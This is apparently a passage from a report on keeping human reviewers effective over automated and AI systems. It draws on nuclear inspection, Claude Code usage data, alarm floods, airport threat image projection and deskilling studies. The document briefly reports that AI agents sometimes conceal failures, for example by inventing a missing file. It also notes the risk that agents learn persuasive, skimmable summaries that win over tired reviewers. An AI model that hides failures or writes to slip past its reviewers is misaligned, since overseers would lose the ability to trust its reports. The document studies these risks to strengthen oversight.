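The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. The absence of accidents alone could not have justified this cut. About 100 reactors running for 25 years without core damage amount to 2,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this shows only that each reactor's yearly risk of core damage is below about one in 800, whereas the NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000.

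The staff therefore looked at more frequent events. Accident precursors, such as a loss of outside power or a failure of safety equipment, had fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half their rate in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of inspection findings above the lowest level of significance had been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before.

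The shutdowns are the most convincing of these figures because they are obvious without an inspection, whereas the number of findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, his written vote on the proposal, Crowell pointed out that baseline inspection had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year per site between 2007 and 2012, compared with 2,012 under the existing programme. A cut of about a sixth cannot explain a 70 per cent fall in findings, and the staff credited much of the fall to improvements at the plants. But the NRC has also raised the threshold for recording a finding, so future totals will look better even if the plants do not improve. Crowell warned that an unknown share of problems would from now on appear only in the plant owners' own records.

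A national average can also hide a bad plant. The staff acknowledged that the trend in precursors did not measure any individual reactor's performance. Crowell cited Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where the lid of the reactor vessel was found badly degraded in 2002, as a reminder that individual owners can fail in a mature industry. Extra inspections can help at such a plant only after someone has found the first signs of trouble, and finding those signs is one purpose of the baseline.

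The commissioners approved most of the proposal on 25 March 2026. The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but the commissioners kept it and made it smaller and less frequent. They also moved a major engineering inspection from every year to every three years, although Crowell had wanted a thorough review of the new programme first. In a separate decision, they agreed to let plant owners lead the security drills that the NRC now runs, while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported.

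The NRC made the cuts partly because of the evidence and partly because Congress had told it to make oversight more efficient and the president had ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Crowell recalled that investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had faulted the NRC for focusing on licensing new plants at the expense of those already running. The commissioners' instructions in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) mention that the agency's resources are again shifting from oversight to licensing.

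The same instructions call for a review of the combined effects within 24 months of related new rules, and allow staff to increase inspection again after "a significant decline in safety performance". They do not define how large a decline is significant. ISO 2859-1 sets its threshold for increasing inspection in advance, at two failed batches out of five, which leaves less room for argument once the budget has shrunk. Crowell had asked the staff to set out indicators and examples of such criteria by the end of 2026.

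### How users of AI agents relax their checks

Most people who use AI agents have no switching rules and decide for themselves how closely to check the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience, using Claude Code data gathered while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

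Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from prior approval to live monitoring. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have developed better instincts about when to intervene.

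The rise in interruptions is equally consistent with users paying no more attention than before. Experienced users may set harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 per cent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

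Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions moved the other way, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a good result too, and it may be, since a better agent needs less correction. But if interventions can rise or fall under good supervision, counting them cannot show whether supervision is good.

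The data therefore show that people give up prior approval as they gain experience, but not that they get better at catching dangerous actions. To test whether they do, Anthropic would have to plant errors in the sessions of beginners and experienced users and compare their catch rates. Giving up approval may make little difference if most users approve almost everything anyway, as the 13.6 per cent catch rate among paid testers suggests. Even so, a user who has seen no disaster in 750 sessions can conclude only that disasters happen in fewer than 0.4 per cent of sessions, assuming each would have been obvious and the agent had not changed.

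The agent changes regularly as Anthropic releases new models. Anthropic found that the agent's longest turns grew smoothly across releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and interpreted this as partly a sign of growing trust. If users judged each model only on its own record, one might expect them to supervise more closely for a while after each release. The trend shows no sign of this among users in general, though it covers a fast-growing population and could hide individuals who did become more careful.

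Users could review fewer actions without giving up the most valuable checks. Anthropic used its model to classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public API, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that classification is roughly right, users could keep requiring approval before those actions and still remove more than 99 per cent of the prompts.

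## Keeping reviewers attentive

Risk tiers and switching rules reduce the number of actions people must review, but someone still has to review the rest attentively. At the imagined waterworks, these are 120 changes a day, including the 20 that are hard to undo. Mackworth's experiments suggest that urging staff to pay more attention would do little, but managers can change the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to do this for people who oversee AI agents. They took most of these from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on AI agents.

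### Arranging the work

Managers can start by capping the number of decisions each reviewer makes. If two reviewers cover each of three shifts at the works, each has 20 changes to review per shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and sharing high-stakes work among several people, but don't suggest a cap. Anthropic's testers had a low catch rate after 50 prompts, so 50 may be too many. The works could find its own cap by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch early and late in a shift. Changes over the cap have to wait until another reviewer is free, because letting the controller go ahead without approval would remove the safeguard on the busiest days.

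Reviewers can stay under a cap more easily if the system groups small approvals into plans. Instead of approving each valve movement, an operator could approve the release of a stated volume of water between six and nine in the morning, with chlorine in a stated range. Claude Code's users reject plans much more readily than single commands. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, so an automatic limit has to hold the controller to the plan. An agent can also finish a batch of work before presenting it for review, but that suits only work that people can still undo.

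Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the system under review. AI agents sometimes hide a failure, for instance by making up a file they could not find, and their own summaries would not reveal this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. At the works, an operator could test a water sample by hand, write down whether to release the water, and only then open the controller's request. Experiments with AI advice give this some support, but people may dislike systems that make them rely less on the advice, so managers should expect requests to drop the extra step.

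Airports rotate security screeners between duties. At one European airport, they moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The fall was only 2 per cent at first but became steeper as the shift went on. There is evidence for rotating screeners, but much less for the 20-minute interval. Operators at the works could alternate between approvals, laboratory tests and rounds of the plant.

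Reviewers need protected time as well. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Employees were meant to check the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An operator who has to clear a queue by the end of a shift is under the same pressure.

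Finally, reviewers should lose nothing by refusing an action. Mitchell and colleagues advise against letting anyone approve work from which they benefit. Even reviewers with no personal stake may side with their employer. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals, in which those working in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. At the works, a refusal could trigger a fixed routine in which the water stays in its tank and a chemist tests it. If the water is good, nobody should blame the operator for the delay. The works should still track needless refusals across the whole team, because they waste time and water.

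The case for giving reviewers protected time and letting them refuse without penalty rests mainly on failures such as Robodebt and the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides. These failures show that pressure can make a review ineffective, but not how much the share of errors caught would rise without that pressure.

### Reducing useless alarms

People who monitor a live system rely on alarms to direct their attention, and too many alarms can leave them worse off than a few. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Lightning started a fire, and during the morning staff shut down every cracking plant unit except one, which they tried to keep running.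 Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and the fires burned for two days.

The staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's investigators. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown the operators that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, an unassessed change to the plant and the attempt to keep the unit running, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

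Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a flood as an alarm rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, the rate was about 25 times the ten-alarm threshold.

The two main references on alarms are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable in steady conditions, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. ISA-18.2 also sets targets of no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes and less than 1 per cent of the time spent in alarm floods. These targets suit large plants with a central control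 room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

Many plants have been far from meeting them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with industry averages of the time.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

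At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, investigators once counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

A plant usually begins by listing the alarms that sound most often, because a few tend to cause much of the load. Some of these "chatter", meaning they switch on and off repeatedly. If the works' low-chlorine alarm sounds below 0.50 milligrams per litre, for example, it will chatter when the reading flickers between 0.49 and 0.51. Engineers can set the alarm to clear only at 0.55, or to sound only when a low reading has lasted several seconds. Other alarms stay on for days because nobody has repaired a sensor or the setting no longer suits the plant. Snelgar, in a student dissertation on one industrial site, found that fixing the worst alarms could cut the alarm rate by 40 per cent.

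If the rate is still too high, a team reviews every alarm and asks what the operator should do about it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm needs a defined response and must leave enough time to carry it out. The team can turn an alarm that needs no response into a log entry. It also ranks the remaining alarms, typically with about 80 per cent at low priority and 5 per cent at high priority. The team has to record and approve each change, because a safety case may depend on the alarm that someone wants to remove.

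Even a good alarm system takes up much of an operator's attention. The works' 120 reviews a day amount to one every 12 minutes. With alarms at the recommended rate of one every ten minutes, a lone operator would have something new to deal with about every five and a half minutes. The two people on each shift could instead split the work, with one reviewing changes and the other answering alarms, and swap regularly.

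### The crash in Tempe

Uber assigned only one attendant to watch each of its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the safeguards failed.

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was designed to handle. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the attendant, and had switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the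 car.

The attendant was on her second lap of a fixed route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive attendant would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to notice. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of attendants in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. A camera in the car recorded the attendant, but Uber rarely checked these recordings. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its attendants and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors.

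After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second attendant back in each car and began monitoring attendants' attention in real time. It re-enabled Volvo's warning and braking systems while its own software was driving. It also changed that software, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Automatic braking is more dependable when a danger develops in seconds, because it works even if neither attendant is paying attention. A second attendant can still notice when the first is looking at a phone, and the car in Tempe had only one attendant.

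### Why approval rates and review times prove little

Companies usually know how often their reviewers approve a system's output and how long they take, but neither figure shows whether the reviewers are paying enough attention to catch an error. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean that the officers deferred to the system or that it was usually right.

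Approval rates are even less informative when errors are rare. If one in 10,000 hard-to-undo changes at the works is wrong and operators refuse only wrong ones, they will approve more than 99.99 per cent of changes whether they catch 20 or 80 per cent of the errors.

The approval rate can also rise because an AI agent has become more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired reviewers may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

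The length of a review is an unreliable measure of the reviewer's attention. A short review may come from an expert or from someone who did not read the request, and a long one may include time away from the task. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

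Trends are somewhat more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise when the work becomes more complex. They also propose a new measure of whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. But they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people can game it. If managers at the works rewarded long reviews, operators could leave requests open on the screen. These figures can help managers decide where to look for a problem, but confirming it requires planted errors.

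### False threats in airport screening

Airports run one of the largest programmes of tests with planted errors, also called seeded tests. Their method, threat image projection (TIP), uses software to insert a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; if not, staff search the bag. The tests measure how many threats screeners detect, and they are also meant to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often.

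Fictional threats are a useful test only if screeners who find them also tend to find real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners. They compared the scores of 474 screeners with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Scores on the fictional threats predicted the covert test results. This is encouraging, because an earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, but the new result comes from a single airport.

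Judging an individual takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability. It reached 0.7 after about 100 tests, provided the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. They cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

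kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 tests per screener give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. A manager should therefore wait for roughly 170 to 390 tests per screener before rewarding or retraining individuals.

Screeners can score well without being good at finding real threats. Some fictional threats are easy to recognise as fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threats that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images had such flaws and looked unrealistic. Screeners may also remember threats that keep appearing, so the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. Because this form of TIP counts only the threats that screeners find or miss, they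 can raise their scores by pressing the button for every doubtful bag. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which makes these tricks more tempting.

Tests also change what people expect. When nearly every threat on the screen is fake, a screener who sees a gun has good reason to think it is a test. This does little harm at an airport, because the screener presses the same button either way. Reviewers elsewhere should likewise treat every suspected error as real and learn only afterwards whether someone planted it. Testers should also vary the errors they plant, since people may come to look only for the familiar kinds.

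Reviewers may not keep catching errors at the measured rate if the tests stop, because errors then become rare again. An organisation that relies on that rate should therefore keep testing.

### Acting on the results

Suppose a chemist outside the operating team adds five false requests a week to the works' 140 requests for hard-to-undo changes. About 3.4 per cent of the requests would then be false, which is within the range that airports use. The chemist bases the errors on past mistakes and keeps them plausible, because operators could spot an obvious error, such as a chlorine dose of zero, without reviewing carefully. The control software must discard a planted change even if an operator approves it, and engineers must prove that it does before the first test. The staff know that tests happen but not when.

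After 12 weeks, the operators have caught 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75 per cent. Chance alone could make this figure higher or lower than their true catch rate, c. In repeated sets of 60 tests, the share caught would vary around c with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/60), and about 95 per cent of results would fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The lowest and highest plausible values of c are therefore the two solutions of

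|0.75 − c| = 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/60)

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. The calculation treats the tests as independent. If one operator or one kind of error accounted for most of the misses, the uncertainty would be greater.

Even the top of this interval is below the 90 per cent required to reduce risk by a factor of 10. At the lower end, 63 per cent, the operators reduce it by a factor of only 2.7. In the earlier example, the works needed to reduce a risk by a factor of 500 and bought a valve that supplied a factor of 50, which left a factor of 10 to the operators. If the operators supplied only 2.7, the valve would have to supply about 185, which requires SIL 2.

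The works should decide how to respond to the results before it sees them, for the same reason it fixes its switching rules in advance. If its safety case requires operators to catch at least 80 per cent of wrong changes, the works could use these rules.

| Caught out of 60 | What the interval shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 55 or more | The catch rate is above 80 per cent | Carry on and keep testing |
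| 42 to 54 | It could be above or below 80 per cent | Do not reduce review, count only on the lower end of the interval, and plant more errors |
| 23 to 41 | It is below 80 per cent | Tighten the automatic limits and make each release smaller until a new set of tests shows an improvement |
| 22 or fewer | It is below 50 per cent | Stop the AI controller's releases and return to the old controller |

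The thresholds are invented, but each follows from the same interval calculation. With 45 errors caught, the works would be in the second row. It could not yet tell whether its operators reach 80 per cent, so it could not rely on them to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, rotated or retrained. These measures may help the reviewer, but retraining may not eliminate automation bias, and the town needs protection in the meantime. The works therefore tightens its limits first and relaxes them only after the operators do better on new tests.

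The results describe the team much better than any one operator. If six operators shared the 60 tests evenly, each would face only ten, and an operator who caught eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent. At that pace, it would take more than two years to give each operator 100 tests. Punishing someone for two misses would be unfair and would encourage the others to refuse good changes or trade tips about the tests.

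If an operator approves a single planted change that could have poisoned the town, and no automatic limit would have blocked it, the works should suspend that kind of change until it has added a limit, even if the operators caught the other 59.

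## Keeping people able to take over

Planted errors show what the waterworks' operators catch on an ordinary day, when all their usual tools are working. If one of those tools fails, the same operators may do much worse. Gan and Gan (2026) separate three possible causes in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An operator may have lost track of the situation and not know that the river has been rising since noon. An operator may defer to the controller and accept a dose that a water sample contradicts. An operator may also know that the dose is wrong but no longer be able to work out the right one.

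A clearer display helps an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing, and an independent water test helps one who defers too readily to the system. An operator who has lost a skill needs practice or training, because neither of these aids will restore it. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, but researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who work with AI.

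### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of six percentage points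 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may not have lost any skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work could have lowered detection. The doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier rate without it, although that difference could be due to chance. Both declines could be explained by haste or by a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

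Three months is also a short time to forget a skill, especially for these doctors, who had an average of about 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied that doctors who get help with one task reasonably shift their attention to others. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses,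 not firm conclusions.

Two other studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not fall in the rooms without AI. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. These results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points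 to a rise of about two. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often with the AI, but after it was removed, their rate did not differ clearly from their starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian result is some evidence against lasting damage, but it is an average over many examinations after the AI was removed, which could mask a dip in the first few. An organisation whose automated tool has just failed depends on how well its staff perform in that early period.

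### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand. On the approach to the airport area, with the autopilot and steering guidance off, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 cases. They missed assigned speeds somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference could have been due to chance.

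The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. None of the 16 had kept practising navigation by radio beacon. When they had to navigate that way, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of 4,686 feet, whereas their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet when they flew by hand along a route held in the flight computer.

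The experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about every two minutes or so. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the automation flying, and 7 per cent without it. Casner and colleagues found a link between mind-wandering and performance on the thinking tasks, and concluded that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation.

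The experiment tested 16 volunteers once, so it cannot show how much they had forgotten. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did measure forgetting, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had declined significantly. Control skills need some practice too. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did.

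The crew of Air France Flight 447 needed both kinds of skill. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigator, the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never identified the problem. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

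According to the BEA, one of the causes was that the pilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They lacked the skill more because they had never learned it than because they had forgotten it. Mitchell and colleagues see the same danger for people who learn a job alongside an AI agent, because they may never develop the knowledge needed to step in.

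### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US federal regulations (eCFR) set a minimum amount of practice for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. At research and other non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

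Operators can work many quiet shifts without practising for an emergency, so the rules also require a written examination and an annual operating test, usually in a simulator. A simulator built to copy a particular plant must respond as that plant would. If trainees use it to qualify, its model of the reactor core must match the most recent load of fuel. The owner must keep testing the simulator as long as it is in use.

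Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, but this rule does not cover the flying between take-off and landing. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and everyday operations because errors in manual handling had increased. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual skills and could not easily determine how often they flew by hand. Gan and Gan cite the FAA's advice and the inspector general's report as an example of a regulator encouraging practice without measuring it.

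Since March 2019, the FAA has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall, skills that the crew of Flight 447 lacked. In 2022 it also issued guidance that encourages airlines to give pilots regular practice in manual flying, but the guidance is not binding. The training rule does not require airlines to count how often their pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

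The nuclear approach is easier to enforce because an inspector can check shift records and test results. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task, so there is no direct evidence that the nuclear one preserves skill better. An hour on shift is also a crude measure of practice. If pilots mostly lose the ability to navigate and diagnose faults, an hour spent watching an autopilot may do little to maintain those skills.

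### Why a better checker can weaken the reserve

Organisations may let skills fade because keeping them no longer seems worth the money. Gan and Gan use "verification capacity" to mean people's ability to detect a specified error without their usual automated aid. They model an organisation that decides how much of this capacity to maintain while an automated checker does most of the checking.

Their model starts with a standard measure of how well someone can tell wrong cases from sound ones:

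d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Subtracting the second term keeps people from scoring well just by rejecting everything. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = what an untrained person can see + trained skill + the automated checker

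Each extra unit of evidence usually helps less than the one before. Suppose people stop 5 per cent of sound cases and an untrained person contributes 0.25, the paper's value. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, one unit of trained skill raises the share of errors caught from 47 to 59 per cent. With a strong checker that contributes 16, the share already exceeds 99 per cent, and the same unit adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the checker fails completely, that unit raises the share from 13 to 30 per cent. But failures are rare, so a manager who weighs the cost of training against its average benefit will buy less training as the checker improves.

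Gan and Gan calculated the cheapest policy for three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each bears the full cost of the errors it misses. The table shows the share of errors each catches after a long time without a failure.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
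| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15 per cent for the one with the worst, so it has not been careless. But it is most vulnerable when a failure happens, and the average does not show this. If the cause of the failure also produces extra errors, as a flood might, the average itself could be misleading.

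A minimum standard removes some of this vulnerability. If the organisation with the best checker had to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker first failed, its costs would rise by about 15 per cent. The other two organisations' costs would not change, because they already meet the standard. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has a further reason to cut training. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bore 30 per cent of the harm, it would catch only 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 per cent.

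These results come from a model, and no organisation has measured them. In the model, people and checkers can substitute for each other, but in practice some tools make an expert's skill more valuable. Gan and Gan propose testing the idea by introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly measuring how well each team works without it.

### How much skill the waterworks needs in reserve

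A plan to retrain people after a failure leaves a gap, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes effect four periods later. The skill they already have must last for the current period and the next three. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout, starting at 1 is not enough, because the level falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. The starting level has to be

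1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the organisation needs 1/q^(L − 1) times the minimum. Training already under way and practice that staff get during the failure both reduce this figure.

Suppose a program at the works flags suspicious requests to release water, and its supplier withdraws it because of a fault. The safety case requires operators to catch 80 per cent of bad releases and allows them to stop at most 5 per cent of good ones, or about one a day. By the formula for d′, they need a d′² of 6.18. An untrained person has a d′² of 0.25, so training has to add 5.93. If operators lose 10 per cent of their trained skill a month and retraining takes four months, they need 1.372 times as much trained skill, or 8.14, on the day the program is withdrawn.

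Operators with that level of skill would catch 89 per cent of bad releases without the program. Operators who started at exactly 80 per cent would fall to 69 per cent after three months. The loss rate is invented, and the real decline could be slower because operators who check every release themselves would get practice. The works can estimate its own rate by running seeded tests months apart with the program switched off. The tests should include plenty of sound requests to show how often operators stop good releases. Even 100 bad and 100 sound requests would be too few to detect one month's loss.

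The operators could also be more cautious during the failure. After three months, they could still catch about 90 per cent of bad releases if they also stopped 20 per cent of good ones. They would then hold back about four good releases a day, instead of one, for a laboratory test. If the town's storage can absorb the delay, this is a quick way to make up for lost skill, and the works can arrange it in advance.

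Caution gives the works more time, but operators keep their skills only by practising. Based on the pilot studies, they should practise judgement more than turning valves. Once a month, each operator could spend a shift choosing chlorine doses for a closed tank without seeing the AI controller's choices. The automatic limits would stay on, and staff could still divert a badly dosed tank. Floods occur on only about ten days a year, so operators should also practise with sensor records from past floods. The chief chemist should log how many doses each operator has chosen unaided and in what kind of water. An operator who misses a quarter's practice would work under supervision before approving releases alone, as at a nuclear plant.

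Such a programme is sensible, but nobody has shown that it works for AI. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Stopping safely instead

An organisation can avoid some of this expense if its system can stop safely when the automation fails. Gan and Gan note that the reserve of human skill can be small or even zero if the organisation can delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. The designers have to ask whether the stopped system will stay safe long enough for the organisation to repair the automation or find someone who can do the job.

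| System | What stopping achieves | What people must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding agent | Prevents further actions, but may leave work half done | Find and undo the damage |
| Colonoscopy with AI | Postpones the examination, at the risk of a later diagnosis | Choose which patients cannot wait |
| Waterworks | Keeps bad water in the tanks while the town uses stored water | Restore safe treatment within hours |
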